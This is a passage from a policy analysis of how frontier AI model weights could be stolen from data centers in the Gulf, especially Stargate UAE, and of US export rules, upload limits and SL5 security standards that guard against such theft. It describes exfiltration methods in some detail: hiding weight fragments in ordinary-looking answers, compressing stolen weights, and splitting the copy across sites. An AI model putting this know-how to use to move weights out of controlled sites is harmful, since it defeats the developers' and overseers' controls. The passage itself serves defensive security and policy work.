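Congress may soon require some kind of check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version didn't require chipmakers to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. Eastland reported that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defense bill, but it was not yet law. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location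 tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

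A more serious problem is that the Commerce Department could choose a weak method. The committee's text lists "periodic" audits as one option, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that smugglers can prepare for inspections unless they are random or come at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers support this objection. Frequent surprise visits to the Gulf also seem unlikely, because the department's export control bureau lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, according to American Security Project.

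Location verification would mainly protect weights by letting a developer refuse to send keys to any machine outside the approved building, so a thief could not use a stolen server elsewhere. It does nothing against a thief who works inside the building. It can also conflict with isolation, because the Fleet Intelligence tool needs a connection to Nvidia's cloud, while the SL5 draft standard would cut the network around the weights off from the outside. To verify locations, a site that follows the draft would need its own trusted computer inside the secure area, or inspectors. Fleet Intelligence also reports short spikes in power use, which side-channel attacks can exploit, though its readings are probably far too coarse to reveal a key.

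### Heavy racks and rented chips

Newer hardware is harder to carry away. Brookings notes that standalone chips such as the H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal. Nvidia's racks of 72 linked GB300 chips weigh well over a tonne and need liquid cooling, so nobody will sneak one out of a working data hall. But a freight company with false papers could still ship one, and Nvidia also sells the same generation of chips in smaller, eight-chip servers. A single diverted rack would have about 20 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough to run several copies of the two-terabyte model.

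A thief may not need to smuggle chips to run stolen weights, because chips can be rented abroad. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in third countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for chips going to any data center that rents more than a set amount of computing power to such companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

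At 32 chips per copy, 750 H100s could run 23 copies of the stolen model. An intelligence service would probably rather use its own machines than upload stolen weights to someone else's. If it did rent machines, confidential computing, which is meant to protect the rightful owner's weights from a data center's operator, would also help hide the stolen weights from the operator.

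## Does it matter whether a foreign site trains, serves or stores a model?

Training produces a model's weights, serving (also called inference) runs the finished model to answer customers, and storage only keeps the files. The Nvidia chips approved for the Gulf can be used for either training or serving, so you can't tell from the number of chips at a site which weights are there. Brookings treats the choice of which workloads go to which countries as a more important policy question than whether to build abroad at all.

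| | Training | Serving | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is on site | Unreleased weights, checkpoints, training code, data and research results | Finished weights and the software that runs them | Encrypted files |
| For how long | Weeks or months per run | Until the developer replaces the model | As long as the developer wants a backup |
| How many copies | One or a few in use, plus perhaps dozens of checkpoints | Dozens or hundreds in use | One or two |
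| Are the weights readable? | Yes, in the accelerators | Yes, in the accelerators | No, if the keys stay elsewhere |
| Who needs access | Many researchers and engineers, plus repair staff | A smaller operations team, plus repair staff | A few administrators |
| What has to leave | Logs and results, then the finished model once | Every answer to every customer | Nothing until the developer needs the backup |

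(These entries are inferences from how the three jobs normally work, and sites will differ.)

### Training exposes the methods too

Besides the weights, a thief at a training site can take the training code, details of the choice of data and the results of failed experiments, all of which help to build the next model. Thiergart and colleagues therefore say that SL5 protection is needed for both the weights and the research and software that would help an adversary develop comparable models.

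Limits on outgoing data do little to protect code and methods because the files are small. At one megabit per second, the two-terabyte model takes half a year to copy, but 100 megabytes of code takes 13 minutes. The methods are probably most useful to a state that has plenty of chips and wants to train its own models, while a state with few chips would get more from finished weights.

Training also needs more people with broad access, because engineers investigate slowdowns, change settings and restart the run when it fails. They can do this from their home country, but then the site needs a remote connection that gives them broad access.

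In other ways a training site is easier to close off. It has no customers, so it needs no open path to the internet, and a courier can carry the finished model out. The weights are also worth little in the first weeks of a run, when the model has learned only a small part of what it will learn.

Brookings notes that training depends far less on location than serving does. Training a model in Abu Dhabi doesn't give a customer in Dubai faster answers. A developer that keeps training at home gives up foreign electricity and perhaps foreign money, but its service doesn't get worse.

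### Serving exposes one model, continuously

A thief who steals weights from a serving site usually gets a model that customers can already query, but the thief can then run it without supervision and change it. The thief would learn much less there than at a training site about how the developer made the model, or about the developer's next one.

Serving a model, however, exposes its weights for as long as the service runs, and in many copies at once. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 tokens a second per copy, a site producing a million tokens a second runs 100 copies, and a thief needs only one. The site must also stay connected to customers day and night, so someone who controls a server there could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary.

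Customers can also use a model's answers to train an imitation of it. But they can do that from anywhere, so a foreign site adds little to this risk.

### Storage can stay locked

A site that only stores weights never needs the key, so forged attestations, memory taps and bribed administrators don't help the host's intelligence service.

This makes storage by far the safest of the three workloads, but the weights fit on one drive, so nobody builds a gigawatt campus just to store them. The encrypted files will more often be at a site that also serves the model and so needs the key. A developer can still shorten the exposure by sending a new model to the site encrypted and releasing the key only on launch day.

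### Reinforcement learning and internal research

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Producing the attempts is the same work as serving, and adjusting the weights afterwards is training.

The two parts can run in different places. In 2025 the American startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model using attempts generated on outside contributors' machines. It published the weights, so theft wasn't a concern. A developer that used a foreign site in the same way would have unreleased weights there, with a newer version arriving after every update. Sending a new copy of the two-terabyte model every hour takes an average of 4.4 gigabits per second. Because the copies flow into the site, a limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop them from arriving, and a thief there could pick the best version.

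Internal research further blurs the line between training and serving a model. Developers' staff and AI agents use unreleased models to write code and run experiments. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI automates AI research, more of frontier models' value will come from this internal work than from customers. Brookings groups "inference for research" with training as work that carries particular risks at overseas sites.

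A promise to do only inference abroad therefore protects model weights less than it seems to. A promise to run only released models at a foreign site, and only for customers, would be more useful.

### How much text equals a stolen model?

Suppose a site produces a million tokens a second, or 86 billion a day. Each token takes four bytes, so the site sends out 4 megabytes of text a second.

2 TB ÷ 4 MB per second = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

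A thief who replaced every answer with pieces of the weights would need 5.8 days to steal them all, but customers would complain within minutes. If the thief could use only 1% of the output unnoticed, the theft would take about 1.6 years.

Sending text to customers takes only 32 megabits per second of outgoing bandwidth, about a thirtieth of an ordinary gigabit connection. A developer can therefore slow a thief greatly by limiting the connection to roughly what customers use.

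Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* develops the idea of upload limits in detail. The author, who says he is not a security expert, gave it about a 25% chance of cheaply stopping every theft that doesn't involve getting past the site's physical security, and about a 60% chance that limits and compression would at least be a useful line of defense. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it restricted outbound traffic to help detect and prevent theft, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). Anthropic described its security measures as protection against non-state attackers, a category that excludes host governments.

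Developers can tighten the limit by compressing the text. In Redwood Research's scheme, the strong model runs in an inner data center, and a weaker model that the developer could tolerate losing runs both inside and outside it. The weaker model predicts each token, so the inner data center only has to send the information needed to correct the prediction. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used a small model to compress chat text to about a tenth of its size in tokens. That is roughly 1.5 bits per token, compared with 32 bits in the example, so the site's entire output would take about four months to add up to the size of the model. Both ends have to compute exactly the same predictions, though, and AI hardware often produces tiny differences that can make the text impossible to decode.

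Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much stricter arrangement, in which a small model writes the answer and the large one only replies yes or no to ten questions about it. This fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve on easier benchmarks, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The small model got much of this gain just by checking its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, it fixed 7.9% of its failures with the large model's help and 6.5% without it, so few customers would pay frontier prices for this arrangement.

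Another option is to check the model's answers for hidden weight data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, reran sampled answers on a trusted machine with the same random seed and flagged words the model was very unlikely to have produced. In their best result, on a 30-billion-parameter model, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to smuggle out weights undetected. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

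The method assumes that the attacker has no physical access and can't tamper with the checking machine, which are strong assumptions in a host country. The developer could run the checks at home, where it has its own copy of the model, but that would mean sending some customer conversations out of the host country, which local data laws may forbid.

### Where output limits break down

These calculations assume that the site sends only text. Sixteen video calls at two megabits per second each use as much bandwidth as a million tokens of text per second. A site that carried 1,000 such calls at once would need a connection fast enough to send out the whole model in a little over two hours.

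Thieves can also compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can be shrunk sixteenfold with little loss of quality if the thief retrains it a little afterwards. At that ratio, the 5.8 days become about nine hours and the 1.6 years become 36 days. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress better, but their evidence is thin. When they compressed a seven-billion-parameter model about tenfold and retrained it much less than the smaller one, it scored 48.5 on MMLU, a common knowledge test, compared with roughly 70 for the original. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

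The limit also has to apply to the combined output of every site that serves the model. If ten sites each allow 4 MB a second, a thief with access to all of them could copy a different tenth of the weights from each and have the full set in 14 hours.

Some measures that keep data inside a site make it harder to keep people out. Redwood Research suggests placing researchers who use a model heavily next to the data center, so that most of their results never leave the local network. For a site in Abu Dhabi, that would mean moving researchers to a place where the host government can pressure them.

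Output limits also don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so they work well against a third country's hackers but poorly against the host.

### Sending only smaller or older models

A developer can also reduce the value of what could be stolen by running only its smaller or older models abroad. If a model's value halves every year, as assumed earlier, waiting a year before sending it abroad halves the loss from a theft. A thief would gain little from a model no better than those anyone can download for free.

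Output limits protect small models less well. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) lists Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, at about 1,560 gigabytes, and DeepSeek's much smaller V4 Flash at about 5.2 gigabytes on each of 32 chips, or 167 gigabytes in all. At 4 MB a second, a thief could copy out a model the size of V4 Flash in under 12 hours. Developers also tend to generate far more text with their smaller models, so a limit set to meet demand would have to be looser. The weaker protection is tolerable only because a developer loses less when a small model is stolen.

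Customers in the Gulf could still use the newest model by sending their questions to a data center in the United States. If the cable route from Abu Dhabi to Virginia is 14,000 kilometres long, the round trip takes at least 140 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a written answer that takes ten seconds to appear, though it would be noticeable in a voice conversation. Speed is therefore a fairly weak reason to put the most valuable weights abroad. Better reasons are scarce electricity in the United States and customers who need their data to stay in their own country.

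A developer could also build a foreign site that can serve models but not easily train them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text but are too slow for the weight updates that chips exchange in a large training run. A group of 128 H100s could hold four copies of the two-terabyte model. The paper proposes this design for checking compliance with treaties, but the slow links would also hinder theft over the network. Inspectors would have to return regularly, because whoever controls the building could rewire the chips.

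### Splitting a model between two countries

If half of a model's layers run at home and half abroad, a thief at the foreign site can take only half of the weights. The stolen half wouldn't work on its own, although a thief with enough chips could try to train a replacement for the missing part.

This arrangement would be slow, because a model produces one token at a time and each token has to pass through every layer before the model can start on the next. With a 140-millisecond round trip, a user would get at most seven tokens a second. A 1,000-token answer would take at least 140 seconds, and a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before it answers would need about 47 minutes. Generation might be a few times faster if a small model predicted several tokens ahead and the large one checked them in a single round trip.

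The first half of the model also has to send the second half much more data than the finished text contains. If it sends 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, a million tokens a second comes to 160 gigabits per second. The site running the first half therefore needs an outgoing connection that could carry the two-terabyte model in under two minutes. The developer should run that half at home, so that the foreign site sends out only tokens.

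These speeds are calculated from assumed figures. Splitting the model might suit overnight jobs, where nobody is waiting for an answer, but for a chat service, running the whole model at home would be simpler and faster.

### What developers have said

OpenAI's announcement of its Abu Dhabi site, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, doesn't say whether the company will train, serve or store models there. In it, OpenAI promises to make ChatGPT available across the UAE and says the cluster could supply computing power within a 2,000-mile radius, an area with up to half the world's population. Those plans suggest serving, but ChatGPT can reach users in the UAE without any weights in the country.

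The host government was more specific, with the Abu Dhabi Media Office saying the site would provide "low latency inferencing", according to Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. That description doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, and it doesn't rule out training.

OpenAI did say that it would use computing power in Britain to serve models. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) says the company's models will run on local computing power for uses such as public services, finance, research and national security, "where jurisdiction matters." OpenAI said it would explore using up to 8,000 accelerators there in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. By contrast, OpenAI said its site in Abilene, Texas, had started running "early training and inference workloads" for its next generation of research.

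Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company was using its chips in the UAE to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others. If the models run on those chips, as the statement implies, finished weights from several American developers are already in the country.

The first phase in Abu Dhabi will be large enough to train models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, lists no working chips at the site but projects the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s by December. That is more than 15 times the number Meta used to train Llama 3. The December date is a rough estimate because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is a year old. Epoch AI expects the site to reach its full gigawatt in early 2028, with the equivalent of about two million H100s. Even if OpenAI uses the site only for serving at first, it could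 start training there later without buying different chips.

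## What do export rules and government agreements require of foreign sites?

No US export rule now specifically limits where a developer may keep its model weights or sets requirements for guarding them there. For a few months in early 2025, it looked as though a Commerce Department rule would stop OpenAI from training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, although nothing in the hardware would prevent it. The department dropped the rule before companies had to comply, and its later rules for the Gulf are almost entirely about chips.

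### The rule that covered weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI diffusion rule) in 2025. The rule required a license to send anyone in any country advanced chips or the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes it as the first rule that would have put export controls on model weights.

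The bureau argued that sending advanced models to any foreign country increases the risk of theft, even if the country is an ally with good export controls and the recipient has passed a government check. It also accepted that American developers may need to build large clusters abroad and store models there to serve foreign customers well. Both points are the judgement of government experts. The bureau's evidence of diversion came from reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, which is weak evidence about the theft of weights.

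The rule was most lenient toward the United States and 18 allies, a group that included Britain, France and Japan but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Outside those countries, a data center company with the bureau's standing approval needed further permission to train a covered model, and it could store the weights only in a building owned or operated by a company from the group.

Stargate UAE would probably have passed the storage test, because G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. OpenAI could then have served finished models there but not trained new ones, except for fine-tuning that used up to 25% as much computing as the original training. If reinforcement learning counted as fine-tuning, a developer could have sent unreleased weights to Abu Dhabi and done up to the last fifth of the model's total training computing there.

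The rule also limited how much a company could build in one place. With the broadest kind of approval, a company could put at most 7% of its AI computing power in any single country outside the group. To own the whole first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed about 14 GW worldwide. (This uses electricity as a rough measure of computing power.)

### What a site would have had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out its security conditions in a supplement to the rule.

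| Area | Main conditions | Would they hinder the host state? |
|---|---|---|
| Building | No windows in the server core; round-the-clock patrols, or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response; parts of the Pentagon's design rules for secure rooms | Only if the guards resist their own government |
| Staff | Sanctions checks for anyone with unescorted access; no former employees of the Chinese government, military or intelligence services; an insider threat program | Hardly, since work for the host's own services was no bar |
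| Suppliers | No dependence on advanced chips or network equipment from Chinese companies, or on equipment on the FCC's Covered List | Hardly |
| Shipping | A security plan agreed with the chip supplier, a record of who held each shipment, protection against tampering, inspection on arrival | Yes, somewhat |
| Weights | Machines that no other organization uses; limits on outgoing data | Yes for theft over the network, no for a drive carried out |
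| Checks | Yearly certification by an approved outside assessor, open to the bureau | Yes, if the assessor looks for it |

(The last column is inference. The bans on Chinese suppliers and former officials also applied to other countries under a US arms embargo.)

The site also had to meet the standard that American agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and have a plan to prevent the seizure of its chips. The operator had to report to the bureau, within 30 days, any theft, loss or tampering during shipping.

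Operators had to limit the outgoing speed of every connection to what its legitimate use required. A connection fast enough to send out the weights within six months could offer only a narrow interface, such as one for questions and answers. For the two-terabyte model, that threshold is about one megabit per second. A site that produces a million tokens a second needs 32 megabits per second, so any large serving site would have needed the narrow interface.

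Overall, the conditions were designed to guard against China. The employment check would have excluded a former clerk in a Chinese ministry but could have cleared an Emirati technician who had spent ten years in Emirati intelligence. The ownership checks also screened for Chinese influence but accepted the host government's influence.

One condition might have gone further by requiring the operator, its parent companies and their staff to have no ties to "military end users", a term that elsewhere in the export rules covers armed forces and government intelligence organizations. Read literally, this would have been awkward for G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls. The bureau never had to clarify whether it intended that reading.

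On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration dropped the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The bureau's officials were ordered not to enforce it.

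The formal repeal took another 18 months. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations, still included the site conditions in late August 2026. On 19 November 2026, a new rule removed both those conditions and the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The arrangement with the UAE

The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in the same week that the bureau abandoned the diffusion rule. According to public summaries, the UAE agreed to protect American technology against diversion, but the summaries included no terms for model weights.

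The framework took 14 months to become regulation. Until then, American companies needed licenses for the chips in their planned Emirati data centers, and approval could take months. In July 2026 the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that can receive many sensitive American goods without individual licenses. Advanced chips sent there still need a license unless everyone who will receive and use them is on an approved list.

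| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license | Other sensitive goods without a license | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but the bureau intends to favor its applications | No | Not applicable |
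| Everyone else | No, unless the bureau adds them to the list | No, unless the bureau adds them | Not applicable |

All of these terms concern chips and other goods. The rule also covers software and technology related to the chips, meaning things like designs and manufacturing know-how. It sets no conditions on guards, staff, building materials or the storage of weights, but it lets the eight American companies bring in security equipment for their data centers, such as thermal cameras.

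Anthropic isn't on the list, but Microsoft is, and Microsoft says it offers Anthropic's models from its chips in the United Arab Emirates.

The exemption in the first row of the table matters for weight theft because the Emirati agencies that could steal weights from a local data center can now also buy the hardware to run them. Running one copy of the two-terabyte model takes 32 H100s, which the armed forces could order from Nvidia without US government approval. The bureau's general bans on harmful uses and users still apply, and the exemption doesn't cover state-owned companies or contractors. But export controls on chips no longer do much to make a stolen model less useful to these agencies.

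The bureau relies partly on its export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against smuggling. An officer who looks for missing chips would have little reason to notice copied weights. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a great partner against Iran doesn't necessarily show that the UAE can keep a data center secure (*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, Wall Street Journal, reprinted in Hindustan Times).

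### What if G42 becomes an American company?

G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies by then or get new approval from the bureau. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a new request, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

Nobody outside the government seems to know what becoming a US company means. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause. It might require only incorporation in an American state, or it might require the sale of a majority stake or a separate board for the most sensitive parts of the business. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal in July that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become mostly American-owned. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM later in the year that Abu Dhabi was more likely to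 keep its current status than to restructure. G42 said only that it has substantial American ties and will follow all applicable rules.

The risk to the weights depends heavily on whether G42 is only incorporated in Delaware or actually sold. Incorporation would leave Sheikh Tahnoun in control. A sale would transfer the data center to owners who would lose money from a theft and have no duty to Emirati intelligence. But a sale would also expose G42's data to American warrants, which Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, said would "fatally compromise" its offer of data centers beyond the reach of US law. G42 therefore has a commercial reason to refuse the ownership that would most reassure a model developer.

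Selling G42 entirely to American owners would remove one way for the host country to gain access, but most of the others would remain. For example, local police would still be outside the fence, and local residents would still be on the staff.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that repealed the diffusion rule also made the latest changes to the terms for foreign sites. It keeps the Emirati arrangement in place, since Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the countries to which exports of advanced chips need a license, with an exception for approved recipients. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists five countries added to the license requirement because of the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for American companies in those five countries are mostly exempt, but the exporter has to report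 them.

The bigger change is that the bureau now regulates what a foreign data center does with its chips after delivery. If a site starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, it needs permission even for machines it installed earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must keep records of how the site checks its customers. If the site won't explain its checks, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

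These checks may help protect weights a little by keeping big Chinese tenants out of the data center. But customers below the threshold need no license, and a small account is enough for someone who wants to attack neighboring machines. The diffusion rule addressed that threat more directly by requiring weights to be kept on separate machines.

The rule may also change. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to give it this authority. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

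The export control on model weights no longer applies, so an American developer can send its newest model to Abu Dhabi without a license specific to weights. General prohibitions remain, such as those on dealing with sanctioned parties, but they depend on who receives the weights and do not require the data center to be secure.

### What G42 and Microsoft have promised

Private agreements partly fill the gap. When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which gives assurances to the US and UAE governments. Its text isn't public. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the next month that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaking its commitments and enforce the penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft would therefore not have to rely on Emirati courts, but financial penalties wouldn't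 undo the theft of a model.

In the same interview, Smith said that model weights could not yet be encrypted while in use, and that Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center for the AI chips and weights, with restricted access. This resembles the weight enclave in the SL5 draft standard. Such a vault would help a great deal against the building's ordinary staff, but its protection against the host government would depend on who held the keys to the inner door and whether they could refuse an official order. Smith presented the vault as an option, so his remarks aren't evidence that Microsoft built one.

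G42 says its *regulated technology environment*, a set of physical and logical controls for American AI technology in the UAE, resulted from the agreement. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said in remarks reported by The National that the US government and Microsoft had heavily informed the design. The physical controls address the risk of diversion, and the logical controls govern who can access the systems. Al Kaissi called the environment "the gold standard", a phrase he credited to the State Department, and rejected suggestions that G42 would relax its controls now that it can buy chips without a license.

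His description is too general to place the site on RAND's scale. Controls on system access could protect weights as well as chips, but he didn't say whether the developer or G42 holds the encryption keys, or whether G42's administrators can reach the machines that run a model. He cited no outside audit. A company that reports to the national security adviser is also poorly placed to vouch for protection against Emirati intelligence, even if its controls against smugglers are good.

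Press claims of a security upgrade at Stargate UAE in April 2026 warrant the same caution. Without a statement from OpenAI, G42 or an official who knows the site, they don't establish that the weights there are safer.

The diffusion rule's yearly outside certification would have addressed part of this problem. A developer could still require a similar certification in its contract with G42, choose the assessor, and publish the conclusion without the details that would help an attacker.

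### Saudi Arabia's license

Saudi Arabia started from nearly the same position as the UAE. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved equal chip purchases by Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42, on the condition that both companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department didn't publish the requirements, so whether they mention model weights isn't known.

The US has since begun to treat the two countries differently. The UAE now has a standing place in the regulations, while Saudi Arabia's Humain still depends on a license that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, as EnterpriseAM reports. Park suggests that closer defense ties and the American export control officer in the UAE help explain the difference. It isn't clear that Humain has comparable supervision.

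The narrower Saudi terms may actually be better for security. A license can carry conditions for a particular building, and the government can refuse the next shipment if the operator doesn't meet them. For the eight American companies in the UAE, Washington has no next license to refuse. It could take a company off the approved list, but that means changing a published regulation and upsetting an ally. (This is an inference from how the two systems work. If the conditions in the Saudi license cover only chip counts, its advantage for weights is small.)

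An American company building its own site in Saudi Arabia would need a license for its chips, because it gets no general exemption like the one in the UAE. When reviewing the application, the bureau could ask how the site will protect the chips, but it isn't required to ask about the model weights.

### NIST's draft guidance

If the bureau did want to ask, it would need a standard to cite. The diffusion rule used NIST's existing catalogue of security controls and added conditions for AI. NIST is now writing SP 800-239, guidance specifically for AI data centers. It released the first public draft in the summer of 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The guidance is voluntary and, at last report, was still a draft.

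According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft covers access, management, computing and data storage. It identifies insiders, compromised firmware and weaknesses in accelerators as threats, and warns that attackers could intercept traffic when several data centers train one model together. It recommends confidential computing, a hardware root of trust and close monitoring of the gateway through which users reach a model. It divides responsibility among the operator, the users and the model's owner, but gives the operator most of the duties. At a foreign site, that could mean relying most on the operator, the party closest to the host government.

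The draft doesn't cover most of what changes when a site moves abroad, including the perimeter and the staff. It leaves those to the separate project mentioned earlier. NIST's page for its workshop on 22 and 23 July 2026, *Securing AI Data Center*, lists construction, supply chains, and physical and personnel security on the agenda. The organizers included the Pentagon's supercomputing program, whose staff probably have experience protecting expensive computers from foreign spies.

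Neither document would bind a data center in Abu Dhabi by itself. NIST's publications often become mandatory through federal contracts, and a company that sells the same service to American agencies might apply the rules everywhere to keep things simple. Otherwise the bureau would have to write the rules into export licenses, and it has already exempted the largest builders in the UAE from needing licenses.

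## Can a foreign site be protected against the most capable states?

No rule requires a developer to protect weights stored in Abu Dhabi against the most capable states. A developer that wanted to do so would have no working example to copy, because nobody has publicly shown a data center anywhere that meets SL5, the top security level on RAND's scale.

Nevo, who led the RAND report that defined the security levels, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against these states. The Gladstone study reached much the same conclusion, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that developers on their current path will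 probably automate AI research before they reach it. These conclusions rest on expert judgement rather than published tests.

The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, mainly for American developers. A site in the Gulf would have to meet the same standard in a country where the government may be the attacker.

### What an SL5 site would look like

The SL5 draft standard (Thiergart et al.) proposes a series of barriers against the billion-dollar operation described earlier, each meant to hold if others fail.

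The outermost barrier is a network with no connection to the outside world. It can link several buildings, including offices, but every machine on it must be in a *red zone*, a room built to ICD 705 rules. The room's walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, normally without windows. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. The two-person rule and the alarm response times described earlier apply to these rooms.

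The weight enclaves are inside this network and run only software that the developer has tested and signed. Nobody may write code interactively in the enclaves. Engineers and AI agents experiment in the wider network and send finished code to the enclaves.

The hardware limit on each enclave's outgoing data restricts legitimate work as well as theft, so the draft suggests ways to send out less data. One is to remove the model's private reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, this cuts the outgoing text by about 95%. Another is to have the strongest model write only a plan, which weaker models outside the enclave carry out.

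The draft gives no figure for how many bits per second should be allowed out, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions are supposed to add most of the controls that existing high-security systems already use. So a site that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still not be at SL5.

### Which controls a developer can meet abroad

Thiergart and colleagues set no rule about which countries can host a site. The table shows who could put each control in place in a country like the UAE, and whether the control would still work if the host country's own intelligence service were the attacker.

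| Control | Who can put it in place abroad? | Would it work against the host? |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connections, signed software only | The developer alone | Yes, for attacks over the network |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | The developer alone | Yes over the network, no for a drive carried out |
| Shielded rooms and racks | The developer, if the host approves the construction and imports | Mostly, if nobody has tampered with the building |
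| Inspection of incoming hardware | The developer, but the host's customs can open it first | Partly |
| Screening of staff | The developer, with the host's records and visas | Poorly for local residents |
| Two cleared people at all times | The developer, with visas if they come from home | Only if the host can't pressure both |
| Alarm response in five minutes | The host, or guards it licenses | No |
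| Protected conduit for cables leaving the secure area | The developer, with the host's consent, for nearby buildings; nobody for a link to the United States | Partly |
| Tamper-resistant accelerators | Nobody yet, in any country | Probably, once they exist |

(The whole table is inference. Nobody has published a test of these controls at a foreign site.)

The network controls are the easiest to apply abroad, because a developer can disconnect a site from outside networks in any country. But this also prevents staff from administering the site remotely from an ordinary office. Under the draft, engineers could work from a red zone in San Francisco over encrypted links, if those links prove secure enough. Without them, code has to arrive on drives, and more of the staff have to live near the site. A host government might also object to a network it can't inspect, as the Emirati regulator did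 with BlackBerry.

Shielding should protect well against a spy in the next building. The draft calls for rack shielding of 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which lets through one ten-billionth of the signal's power. The strength of a radio signal in open air is inversely proportional to distance, so an antenna that could read an unshielded rack from a kilometre away would have to be within about a centimetre of one shielded to 100 decibels. Real shields leak around doors, pipes and cables, and the draft leaves open whether every site needs this much shielding.

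Few commercial builders will have done this before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that existing standards rarely recommend enough protection against such emissions except in classified buildings. The SL5 Task Force is developing AI705, an AI version of ICD 705, which is listed on NIST's July 2026 workshop agenda (NIST 2026). In Abu Dhabi, the developer would also need agreement from G42, which is constructing the building, and the host country's planning officials might see the drawings.

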